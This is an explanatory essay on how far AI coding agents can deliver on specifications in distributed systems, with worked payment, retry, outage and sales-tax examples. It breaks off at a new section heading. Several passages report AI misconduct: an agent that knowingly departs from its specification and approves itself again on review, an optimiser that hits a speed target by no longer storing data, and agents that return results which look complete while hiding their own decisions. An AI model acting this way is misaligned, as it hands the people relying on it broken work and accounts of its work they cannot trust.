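# Can AI coding agents deliver on specifications when nobody can foresee every effect on the system?

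## What does a specification say, and what does it leave out?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or the GitHub Copilot coding agent, is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits it, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that such tools now produce whole functions, modules and systems from brief prompts, often without human guidance along the way. The person who writes the prompt usually knows what the change is for but seldom knows everything it will do once it runs, especially in software that spans many machines. Whether an agent can still deliver what people wanted depends first on the information it receives.

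Most large online products are distributed systems, which consist of many programs on many machines working together over a network. A program that does one job for the others is called a service. A web shop, for example, might have separate services for stock, checkout and invoices. Someone who wants to change a service opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the main codebase. Automated tests usually run at the same point. These are small programs that feed chosen inputs to the code and compare the results with expected ones. One of their main purposes is to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change but don't work after it.

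The builder, human or agent, starts from a specification, which is a statement of what the software must do. It may be one line in a chat window or a long document. Some teams write parts of it in mathematical form so that a computer can check code against those parts.

### Specification, assumption, requirement

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which separated three kinds of statement that engineers had tended to run together. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, gives their definitions. A requirement (R) expresses what the customer desires. A domain assumption (K) describes how the surroundings of the software are, whatever the software does. A specification (S) is a wish too, but one that a programmer can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. The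 three belong together in one argument:

S, K ⊢ R

This means that if the software meets S and the world is as K describes it, then R follows. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses E instead of K, and the sign in the middle stands for a deduction that must hold without any further knowledge of the world.

Programmers need a specification rather than R itself because software cannot directly detect or control most of what customers care about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the controlling computer cannot detect when somebody enters. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the barrier. The specification may therefore mention only those signals. It may constrain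 only the ones the computer controls, and its conditions may depend only on what has already happened. Whether locking the barrier keeps out visitors who haven't paid depends on facts about turnstiles, such as that a locked barrier does not move. Zave later summed up the 1997 paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing".

Now take a request that a web shop might give to a coding agent: "If the payment call fails, retry it." The payment call is a message from the checkout service to an outside payment provider, asking it to charge a card. Spelled out, the request becomes:

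- S: the checkout service makes up to three attempts and stops at the first reply that confirms payment.
- K: a repeated call does not charge the card twice.
- R: the customer pays once.

Suppose the agent implements S correctly and a customer buys shoes for 40 euros. The provider receives the first call and charges the card, but the network loses the reply, so the checkout service sends the call again. If the provider recognises the repeat, it confirms the existing payment, but if it treats every call as a new order, it charges another 40 euros. In the second case, the service has still satisfied S, since it made two of the three permitted attempts and stopped at the first confirmation. But because K was false, the customer has paid 80 euros, which violates R.

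The person who made the request probably used "fails" to mean that no money moved. The checkout service cannot detect whether money moved, only that no confirmation arrived. Whoever writes the code therefore has to treat a missing confirmation as a failure, which is harmless only if a missing confirmation always means no charge or if retrying cannot charge the customer again.

A common fix is to attach the same identifier to all three attempts, so that the provider can discard repeats. S then handles some of what K had to assume, but K must still include the assumption that the provider remembers identifiers for long enough, and for every type of payment. Writing the argument out also reveals a problem unrelated to double charging. S and K together guarantee *at most* one payment, so if the provider is down during all three attempts, the customer pays nothing and R fails again. Either K needs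 another assumption, about how long outages last, or someone has to reword R.

### Three ways to fail

If R follows from S and K, a bad result has three possible causes: the agent violated S, an assumption in K was false or missing (as with the outage), or the software achieved the stated R but the stated R was incomplete. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division for coding agents. It describes an evaluation gap, where the checks accept code that violates the written requirements; a model gap, where the assumed environment differs from the real one; and a requirement gap, where the written requirements differ from what people want.

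An agent can understand S and still violate it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a task in a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The agent had to write a method that repairs failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. It first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct, but then chose to merge everything, which lets new data overwrite good fields. It noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang then had agents report such departures before writing any code, as if advising the people who wrote the task, and recheck each one against the text. On a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, this raised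 one model's pass rate from 44% to 50%, averaged over four runs. In a single-run comparison, only asking the agent to check its plan for mistakes barely changed the pass rate (44.2%, against 43.4% with no intervention). Some violations of S are therefore choices the agent has already justified to itself, and it tends to approve them again when simply asked to review its plan.

False assumptions have been documented for longer, much of the time outside software companies. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose handbrake releases when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the controller can fully meet its specification and still release the brake when the driver doesn't intend to move. Van Lamsweerde also cites an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking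 logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false on a film of water.

Jackson points out that K also has to describe the world as it will be *after* the new software is running, and new software changes its surroundings, sometimes in ways that are very hard to predict. This matters a good deal for large systems. For example, the payment provider has to cope with repeated calls once the shop has begun to send them, not just today.

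An incomplete R is the hardest of the three to notice while doing the work, because nothing in the documents is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues recount how an automated optimiser, given the task of speeding up a data store, delivered about six times the throughput by no longer storing the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them on demand. The written requirements did not include keeping what clients put into the store, which Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to write down either. In the payment example, "the customer pays once" does not specify how long the customer may have to wait while the three attempts run, or whether a card that the bank has refused should be tried again at all. In a smaller example from Lahiri, "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or keeping none. Analysing the code cannot settle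 which is meant because, according to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

So showing that an agent delivered the specification takes different evidence from showing that it delivered what people wanted. Checking code against the specification can reveal only breaches of the specification. Krentsel and colleagues argue that even a flawless mathematical proof shows only that the program meets the written requirements in the assumed environment. They do allow exceptions. A specification for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state the wanted result for every possible pair of inputs, leaving nothing open about the sums. Timing, power use and behaviour in heat would each need a separate statement.

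Jackson regarded the separation as a virtue because a specification lets programmers reason about their program without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. In practice, programmers knew a fair amount about both. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) describes a developer with a work ticket that gave little detail, who knew how the system was built, remembered earlier discussions and could walk over and ask questions. An agent has only its training and the context it is given, and it guesses the rest. That argument is based on experience at one company, not measurement, but it identifies something the S, K and R scheme leaves out. The scheme worked tolerably with incomplete documents because the people reading them could draw on knowledge from elsewhere.

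### What has to stay the same

Practically every specification leaves out what must stay the same. "Retry the payment call up to three times" describes the new behavior without mentioning that stock counts, invoices, refunds and the login page must work as before. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines this omission. The term "frame problem" comes from artificial intelligence research, where logicians had found it easy to describe what an action changes but tedious to describe everything it doesn't.

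The usual way to specify an operation precisely is to write a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds after it. If the second condition is "the order is marked as paid", code that marks the order as paid and also empties the customer's address book satisfies it. To rule that out, the writer has to add a line for each field the operation must not change. A system with 50 operations and 200 stored fields needs about 10,000 such lines, and each new field can add as many as 50 more. Borgida and colleagues proposed stating, for each field, which operations may change it. For example, the stock count of an item changes only through a sale, a return or a delivery. Two hundred of these statements replace the 10,000 lines, and compiling them tends to remind the writer of things the specification has left out.

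The remedy works for things named in the specification, but a running system has many unnamed properties, such as how quickly the checkout page responds or how much traffic the provider receives. Adding a clause saying that nothing else may change would not help. Every retry takes time, uses memory and sends messages, so read literally, the clause would forbid the feature. Somebody has to think of the side effects first and then decide which ones matter.

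Instead of such a list, most teams have their old tests, each of which checks one thing that somebody once thought worth protecting. If an agent's change has a systemic effect, meaning a consequence outside the part that was changed, and no one has written a test for it, the effect will go undetected. The agent's report that all tests pass will still be accurate.

### Requirements that only building reveals

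*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons why writing better specifications, and writing them earlier, can help only up to a point. First, the available technology may force a change. A programmer who implements a stack (a pile of data items, last in, first out) as a fixed-size array gives it a maximum depth, which the specification did not mention. Second, a choice made while building may suggest something better than the original request. An editor's search command built on an existing pattern-matching routine can offer wild cards with little extra work, and the customer may well want them once they are available.

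Both can happen in the payment example. The agent may find that this provider does not accept identifiers for repeated calls, so S has to become a different procedure, perhaps one that looks up the status of the first charge before trying again. Or the shop's existing payment library may already space out its attempts, and the team may prefer that to what it asked for.

By contrast, Daniel Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at Waterloo, argues in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* that programmers should wait for the full specification before they start coding. Studies from 1981 to 2003 put the median cost of fixing a requirements error during coding at about ten times the cost of fixing it during the requirements stage, and Berry uses the same multiplier for correcting code. If early code costs C and a tenth of it is wrong, the corrections cost 10 × 0.1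 × C = C, so the total cost doubles. Berry then applies this calculation to AI. If a quarter of generated code is wrong, correcting it would cost 2.5 times as much as writing the code by hand. This estimate is weak because the quarter comes from reports on early ChatGPT and the multiplier comes from human work on human-written code. Berry presents the estimate as a hypothesis for which no satisfying test exists.

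The tenfold figure should be taken more seriously, but it measures the cost of discovering a problem late, not whether anyone could have discovered it earlier. Berry's view on that question is closer to Swartout and Balzer's than the lecture suggests. Slides by Berry (1997) compare requirements to contracts, which are hard to get right because they have "to cover all unanticipated situations before they are known".

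When a team hands a finished specification to an agent, the discoveries that Swartout and Balzer expected still occur, but they occur during the agent's run. A human programmer who noticed the missing identifier would probably have asked someone about it. An agent may stop and ask, or it may make the decision itself and return what Tacheny and colleagues call "a result that looks complete". The pull request then includes that decision but doesn't mention the question behind it.

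Tools for spec-driven development, such as GitHub Spec Kit and AWS Kiro, have the team write a structured specification before the agent begins, which should help with what the team can foresee. A method from Tacheny and colleagues freezes the written intent while the agent builds, then returns the change to the planning stage if the result has altered anyone's understanding of it. About ten employees at one firm have opened 19 changes this way, and the evidence so far is that most of the employees like the method.

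An easier step is to give the agent K and R along with S. An agent that knows the customer must pay only once can search the provider's documentation for what happens to repeated calls, while an agent given only the line about three attempts has no particular reason to look this up.

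## Why is it hard to predict what a change will do to a large distributed system?

The payment provider has at least documented how it treats repeated calls. Much of what determines the effect of a change in a large system is undocumented. Another team's program may rely on behaviour that nobody promised, and you can find that out only by reading its code. Other effects appear only when many programs run together under load.

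### Dependencies that nobody declared

Engineers keep large systems manageable through interfaces. An interface is the set of operations that a program offers to other programs, with a description of what each operation does but not how. A team that keeps to the description should be able to rewrite the code behind it without breaking other programs. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on code that much of the company's software relies on, found that even trivial changes could break programs far away. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is in the description. His colleague Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law.

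Suppose the web shop's stock service returns the items of an order as a list. Its documentation promises no particular sequence, but the list has always been alphabetical. The warehouse shelves are alphabetical too, so the program that prints picking lists keeps the items in the sequence it receives. An agent asked to make the stock service faster replaces the database query, and the items now arrive in whatever sequence the database returns them. The service still does everything its interface promises and passes all its tests, but the warehouse staff have to walk back and forth between shelves to collect an order. Other programs can also come to depend on the service's speed. If it has always answered within 50 milliseconds, another team may have set its program to stop waiting after 200. A change that raises the answer time to 250 milliseconds then breaks that program, even though the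 service still returns the same results.

Even a careful reading of the stock service's code will not reveal either problem, because the evidence is in the code of the programs that use it. If some of those programs belong to other companies, nobody at the shop can read their code.

Programs can also fail together when neither team has taken a shortcut. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) examined 55 public incident reports from the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They attributed 11 of the incidents to what they call cross-system interaction failures, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification and the fault lies in a discrepancy between the two. In one case at Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage for the company's User-ID system. Zero was a reasonable value for a monitor with nothing to measure,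 but it is also what a monitor would report for a service that nobody uses. The program that allots capacity treated the zero as a forecast of demand and cut the User-ID system's share, causing an outage that reached YouTube and Gmail.

The 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight damaged other services that customers relied on. The one-in-five figure covers only published incidents, and cloud companies mostly publish severe ones. The reports also give little detail, so Tang and colleagues had to use judgement to classify them.

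To find causes in the code, they collected 120 more cases from seven open-source data systems, whose developers discuss faults in public. One involves Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates computing capacity in units called containers. Flink requests the containers it needs and repeats the request every 500 milliseconds. If YARN takes longer than that to respond, Flink adds the unanswered requests to the new one. Larger requests take YARN longer, so more of them go unanswered, and YARN soon has thousands to handle. Flink's design assumed that YARN would respond within 500 milliseconds, which YARN did not guarantee. In a simpler case, a job failed because the analytics system Spark checked that every file it read had a size of zero or more, while the storage system HDFS reports the size of compressed data as −1.

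Tests that each project runs on its own code will not find such discrepancies, and a test across the boundary takes more work because somebody has to install several systems together. When Tang and colleagues built one for Spark and the data warehouse Hive, it exposed 15 previously unknown discrepancies, nine of which the developers have acknowledged. So people can find many of these faults before they do harm if someone does this testing. But there is more and more to test as companies divide their software into ever smaller services. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that each service becomes simpler while the interactions become more complex and varied. Ten services can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, although in practice only some of the pairs communicate.

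About three quarters of the 120 failures showed up as crashes, which are at least noticeable. Software can also violate a guarantee without producing an error message. A storage system might report that it saved three copies of a file when it saved only two, and nobody would know until both were lost. Chang Lou, Yuzhuo Jing and Peng Huang studied 109 silent failures from nine widely used systems in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (2022). Most of the failures violated guarantees that dated from the system's first stable release, so neither people nor agents changing such a system can assume that only the new features need watching.

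Monitoring only partly makes up for this. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, attribute most major breakdowns in cloud services to subtle faults, because companies have plenty of machines to replace a part that stops outright. In a gray failure, the programs that check for faults may detect nothing while users have problems. For example, a server can reply promptly to a health check that sends one tiny message a second, even though every large upload stalls. Lou (2023), in *Enhancing Cloud System Runtime to Address Complex Failures*, adds that failures become harder to detect as cloud systems grow. The absence of alerts after a change is therefore only weak evidence that nothing broke.

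### Looking for effects before they happen

Teams try to work out in advance which parts of a system a change may affect. This practice, called change impact analysis, uses the code, records of the running system and the history of earlier edits.

Code analysis usually starts from a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. If someone changes how the checkout service calculates an order total, a tool starts at the changed function and follows the calls backwards to everything that may reach it, such as the discount code and the confirmation page. The graph covers only one program, so it leaves out the invoice service, which receives the total in a message over the network, and a nightly bookkeeping job, which reads it from a database. The graph also contains every call that *could* happen, so if half the program uses the function, a reviewer gets a list of 4,000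 possible effects with no indication of where to look.

A run-time trace does follow a request across the network. The first service gives each incoming request an identifier, later services pass it along, and a log records the route. Last week's traces would show that the invoice service handles the order total, but they would miss the tax export that runs every January and the standby route used when a data centre fails, because neither was used last week. Companies with heavy traffic also tend to keep only a sample of their traces, so rare routes are even less likely to appear.

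Past edits can reveal connections that neither method finds. If 18 of the last 20 pull requests that changed the total calculation also changed the invoice template, a tool can suggest the template to the next person who edits the calculation. But the tool will miss a dependency that has never required anyone to edit both files. It can also miss dependencies between teams that keep their code in separate repositories, because there may be no record linking their edits.

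A coding agent can use all of these and read far more than a colleague would have time for. It may well find the warehouse program that relies on alphabetical order, if it has access to the warehouse team's code. But call graphs and edit histories don't show how many calls arrive per second, how long each one waits or what hardware it runs on. Traces do record times, but only under the load on the day they were collected.

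The alternative to analysis is to run the changed system and see what happens, but a system can have too many configurations to test them all. A product with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take about two years, and a twenty-first setting would double that. Testers can instead use eight well-chosen configurations, which are enough to include every combination of values for every *pair* of the 20 settings. These tests catch any fault that depends on one or two settings but may miss one that depends on three. Software versions also vary within the system. While a change spreads through thousands of machines, old and new versions run side by side for a few hours and read each other's data, and few teams reproduce that mixture in a laboratory.

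This kind of hidden dependency caused an outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. At 11:05 UTC, the company changed the access permissions of a database. One of its programs regularly queried that database for a list of a table's columns, which it used to write a configuration file for the software that distinguishes human visitors from bots. The query did not specify which copy of the table to use, because only one had been visible to the program's account. The change made a second copy visible, so the query returned duplicates and the file grew. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 entries, far above the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to the affected sites got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

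Clearer permissions and a fixed memory limit are each good practice by themselves. They were linked by an unwritten assumption in K that the account could see only one copy of the table. A call graph of the bot software would not have shown this link because it contains no database permissions, and neither would a trace of a visitor's request, which begins after the file already exists. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The change had reached only part of the database cluster, so each new file was right or wrong depending on which part had answered, and the network kept recovering and failing again.

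### Failures that exist only under load

Someone who knew where to look could have found the Cloudflare fault in the code. An emergent failure may have no such fault to find, because it arises from the interaction of parts under conditions that no part's specification describes.

Retries are the standard example, and the web shop's request ("If the payment call fails, retry it") is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the customer's phone app calls the checkout service, which calls the shop's payment service, which calls the outside provider, and each tries its call up to three times. A different team wrote each layer, and each team's rule is sensible on its own. If the provider is down, the payment service calls it three times before reporting failure to the checkout service, which then calls the payment service again, and so on up to the app. One purchase can therefore send 3 × 3 × 3 =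 27 calls to the provider.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. The calls continue until one succeeds or all 27 have failed, so if each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number per purchase is

1 + p + p² + … + p²⁶

A checkout service might retry failed calls to a provider, making up to 27 attempts per checkout. When one call in ten fails, it makes an average of 1.11 calls per checkout, a small increase in load for a more reliable checkout. That average rises to 2 when half the calls fail, 9.4 when nine in ten fail, and 27 when they all fail. The extra load is negligible until the provider is in trouble, and then it rises sharply.

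Retries can also prevent the provider from recovering. Say the provider can handle 1,000 calls a second and the shop sends 600 purchases a second. A brief network fault leaves a queue of unanswered calls. By the time the provider reaches a call in the queue, the payment service has given up on it and sent another, so the provider spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. No purchase gets its confirmation, so every purchase goes through all 27 attempts, and 600 purchases a second become 16,200 calls a second, even though the network fault has ended. If customers keep trying, the queue shrinks only once purchases drop to about 37 a second, since 37 × 27 is just under 1,000. These figures assume that the provider works through calls in order of arrival and that the layers don't space out their attempts, as careful programmers would make them do. The shop's specification permits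 every one of these calls. Jackson's warning that new software changes its surroundings applies here, because the retries stop the provider from answering promptly.

Load redistribution has a similar effect without repeated calls. Ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second might share a total of 850, or 85 each. If one fails, a traffic manager protects users by spreading its share over the other nine, which can handle the resulting load of about 94 each. If two fail, the same redistribution gives the remaining eight 106 each, which is more than they can handle. A third then fails, the load on the others rises to 121, and soon all ten servers are down.

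A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Engineers used to have a different name for almost every variety, including retry storms and death spirals. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Nathan Bronson and three colleagues proposed that many of them were the same thing. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, describes three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload without help. In the vulnerable state, everything works, but a temporary overload can start a process that multiplies the work. In the metastable failure state, the system is permanently overloaded and gets almost nothing useful done.

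Their example is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. The operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests. The system can now serve 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache refills only from the database's answers, and an overloaded database gives few. The operator could avoid this danger by never serving more than 300 requests a second, but then the cache would be nearly pointless. Companies routinely choose the vulnerable state because it is much cheaper. According to Huang and colleagues, nobody can properly analyse what that choice will lead to in a complex system when load rises or messages get larger, so how much vulnerability to accept is "a best guess".

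Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures at a range of organisations, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The sample is small, and some of the classifications were judgement calls. The outages lasted from 1.5 hours to more than three days, and retries sustained over half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or release, or old, undetected bugs, and 45% of the cases had more than one trigger. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to end the overload, for instance by turning requests away.

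They also had inside information on a failure at Twitter, in a mature service that its engineers stress-tested regularly. On a busy day, a test at peak load made the queue of jobs longer. Waiting jobs occupy memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which automatically clears memory the program no longer needs. This took processor time from the jobs, so they slowed down and the queue grew further. The peak came at about minute 48. The operators began to turn traffic away at minute 83 and turned away more at minute 106. By then the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer. The success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after a restart.

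When Huang and colleagues reproduced the loop in a small Java program, the outcome depended on how busy the program was. At high request rates, a short stall was enough to make it fail, while at low rates it mostly recovered unless the stall was very long. The same pause from a change can therefore be harmless on a quiet Sunday night but take the service down on a busy Monday morning, so a test result obtained at one level of load does not carry over to another.

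### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of online services for email, documents and meetings. Connections to Exchange Online, its email service, and to many of the other services pass through a large group of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows update on these servers to fix an earlier problem, and the update introduced a latent defect, one that does no harm until particular conditions occur. According to Microsoft's (2026) final report of 20 November, the defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses and was not present in standard Windows.

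The problem was a lock, which programmers use to ensure that only one process at a time works on some shared data. The others have to wait, and when many processes need the same lock, engineers call it lock contention. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the contention used up the servers' processors and memory, and that it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

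More powerful machines can do worse because they can take on requests faster than the lock can serve them. To use invented numbers, suppose each request needs the lock for 10 microseconds. The lock can then serve at most 100,000 requests a second, however many cores the machine has. If each core can process 5,000 requests a second, a machine with 8 cores processes 40,000 and the lock is busy 40% of the time. A machine with 32 cores could process 160,000, but the lock allows only 100,000, and the rest pile up. Microsoft ran its load tests on older, weaker hardware. That is a stricter test for most faults, since a weak machine runs out of capacity sooner, but it was a more lenient test for this one because weaker machines put less load on the lock.

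Microsoft then released the update in its normal stages. It reached the whole world over several weeks with no sign of trouble and ran for more than three months, according to the preliminary report of 15 November, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, caused Teams traffic to move from one of the company's two gateway systems to the other. This automatic precaution normally prevents disruption, but Exchange Online depends on the second gateway. The gateway's load rose, the pattern of its traffic changed, and individual servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of its capacity was already missing, according to the preliminary report. With 14% of servers gone and the same traffic, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more.

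North American traffic then approached its daily peak. At 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, engineers received a high-priority alert about Exchange Online. As servers locked up, the traffic manager sent their users to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If traffic had stayed constant, each remaining server would have received five times its normal traffic. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into units to keep a failure in one region from reaching others, but a separate issue prevented this from working, and the outage became global.

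The engineers took three hours to establish that the high load came from missing servers and not from users sending more traffic than usual. They restarted machines and moved traffic around, but by 22:00 UTC this had not worked. Servers that came back received the traffic that had been waiting for them and stopped responding again, as happens in a metastable failure. Microsoft's case differs from the pure form because Huang and colleagues hold that no specific bug is the root cause of a metastable failure, and Microsoft did find such a bug. However, Huang and colleagues list latent bugs among the triggers and lock contention among the things that can sustain the overload.

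The change was months old and the usual ways of undoing one could not reverse it quickly, so the engineers wrote a new update that restored the code's earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday and brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). The impact ended at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report, adds that Microsoft kept monitoring the system and clearing delayed email until early Saturday, then declared the incident resolved.

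Microsoft's preliminary and final reports seem to differ on why capacity was short. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing servers to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", but in the final report it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Both explanations could be true if the maintenance went wrong or overran. Otherwise, the final report's explanation stands, because that report replaces the preliminary one.

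On 13 November, with recovery still under way, Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, 2026). There is no evidence against this, but Microsoft ruled out AI before it had finished working out what had happened. The same statement traced the problem to an earlier network capacity upgrade, and the final report a week later gave a different cause.

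In its final report on the Outlook outage, Microsoft names three conditions that set off the defect: reduced capacity, the shift of Teams traffic and peak North American traffic. It adds that these conditions are within normal operating parameters, even in combination. The gateway should have coped with them, and without the defect there would have been no disruption. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the dormant bug, the reduced capacity and the failed containment as the factors behind the outage, but the final report doesn't support the title's suggestion of a freak coincidence.

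That matters for deciding which of the three kinds of failure this was. If the gateway's specification requires it to keep responding within normal operating parameters, the July update violated S. The tests missed the breach because K included the false assumption that a production server behaves like the weaker machine in the laboratory. The traffic manager did what its designers intended when it moved users to healthy servers, but its K, that healthy servers have room for them, was false that day. It is harder to establish from outside whether R was incomplete, for example because it required mailboxes to be reachable but didn't specify how many users a single fault may cut off. Exchange Online cannot switch to another gateway "for scale reasons", as Office Watch quotes, so the fault on 12 November cut off nearly everyone.

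One event can thus combine several of these failures. An agent assigned only the July fix would have seen little of this, because it would have been repairing a known problem in a Windows component. The behaviour of Teams and the traffic manager's rules would not have seemed relevant.

### Nobody looked, or nobody could have known

Much of what caused these outages could have been foreseen. The Microsoft defect depended on the number of cores, and Microsoft already had machines with enough cores in production. A load test on one of them, with traffic at the top of the normal range, would have had a good chance of exposing the defect, without anyone having to predict that Teams would switch gateways on that particular Thursday. Cloudflare could have run its query once under the new permissions. Multiplying out three attempts at each of three layers takes a few seconds once somebody knows that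 the three layers exist. The effort each check required looks small next to the outage, but beforehand these were a few checks among thousands that somebody might have made.

Other effects could not practically have been predicted. The shop cannot search an outside customer's private code to see whether it relies on alphabetical order. No team can test a million configurations for each pull request, so a fault that needs five particular settings will usually reach production. Twitter's engineers had run their service for several years and stress-tested it regularly, but it still failed during one of the tests. In principle, all these effects could be calculated, because programs determine what computers do, but the calculation would need a copy of the whole system, including its users.

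Which effects can be foreseen in practice depends on how much work it takes to find them, and tools can reduce that work. *CSnake*, a tool by Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), injects faults into distributed systems and links the ways they spread into longer chains, to detect self-sustaining cascades before they occur in production. Coding agents may reduce the work further, because an agent can read every program that calls the stock service in the time a colleague needs to find out who owns them. It is fair to blame an agent for adding a third layer of retries without checking whether there were already two, but it makes less sense to blame it for not knowing how much traffic a service can take before it fails, when the people who run the service don't know either.

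## What changes when one feature must obey different laws in different places?

Laws vary by state and country, and they lie outside the system, unlike its behavior under load, which someone with enough access can measure. People who ask for a software change rarely mention laws, but hardly anyone wants software that breaks them, so legal duties are part of the requirement R even when nobody has written them down.

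A small difference between two laws is enough to cause trouble. Massachusetts exempts the first $175 of the price of a pair of shoes from sales tax and charges 6.25% on the rest. New York State exempts a pair that costs less than $110, but charges 4% on the whole price of a pair that costs $110 or more. On a $200 pair, a shop therefore owes $1.56 in Massachusetts and $8.00 in New York, where cities and counties may add their own tax.

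Suppose the checkout service has one function for all such exemptions, which taxes the whole price if it is above a threshold. That is right for New York, but it overcharges customers in Massachusetts, who pay $12.50. An agent asked to fix the Massachusetts tax changes the function to tax only the part above the threshold. The Massachusetts tax is now correct and its tests pass. In New York, the same function now charges (200 − 110) × 4% = $3.60, which is $4.40 too little per pair, and the shop may not find out until an audit.

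### From one rule to 720 cases

Say the shop sells in 30 jurisdictions to 3 types of customer (private buyers, businesses and charities). It has 4 product classes (adults' shoes, children's shoes, books and downloads), and 2 versions of the tax rules are in use. That makes 30 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 720 cases. Another jurisdiction would add 24 cases, and a third version of the rules would add 360. The shop needs two versions because an old rule can still apply after a new one replaces it. If the rate changes on 1 July, a customer who bought shoes in June and returns them in July must get back the tax at June's rate.

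Many of the 720 cases will have the same answer, but somebody has to read the law to find out which. Testing only pairs of values, as teams do with technical settings, would still take at least 120 tests, because each of the 30 jurisdictions must be paired with each of the 4 product classes. It would also miss exemptions that depend on three facts at once. A computer can run all 720 tests in seconds, but a person must first work out the right answers. A tax adviser who spent 20 minutes on each case would need 240 hours, or six working weeks, and the shoe example shows that one price per case isn't enough.

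Dates cause errors that are easy to overlook, because the version of a law in force today may not be the one that applies to the case. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied a Korean rule that determines whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, which brings tax and financing benefits. In 2015 the test changed from staff and capital to revenue. A transitional article, which is not in the main text of the law, let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rule as a program and compared its results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the program matched 83–86% of the statements when it left out the transitional article and 89–90% when it included it.

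US income tax poses a different problem because the amounts for each tax year are published the autumn before. A program that picks the newest document in December will therefore apply next year's amounts to this year's income. Bae found that using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the test returns.

The checkout service also has to work out whose rules apply. When a private buyer in the EU buys a download, the tax depends on where the buyer lives, which the service cannot detect, just as the computer at the zoo's turnstile could not detect the fact it needed. The service receives a billing address, a network address and a card number that identifies the bank's country. For a Dutch student in Vienna, these may well point to two countries. EU rules generally have sellers collect two pieces of evidence that agree, which settles most purchases, but the program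 needs a rule for the rest.

Sometimes two laws apply and the shop cannot obey both. A customer in Germany may ask the shop to delete her data while a tax law requires it to keep her invoice for years. The EU's data protection regulation has an exception for duties under EU or member-state law, but it doesn't cover duties under other countries' laws. The shop then needs a lawyer's decision, or it has to change what it records so that no document falls under both laws, because more careful programming can't resolve the conflict.

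### When traffic may not leave the country

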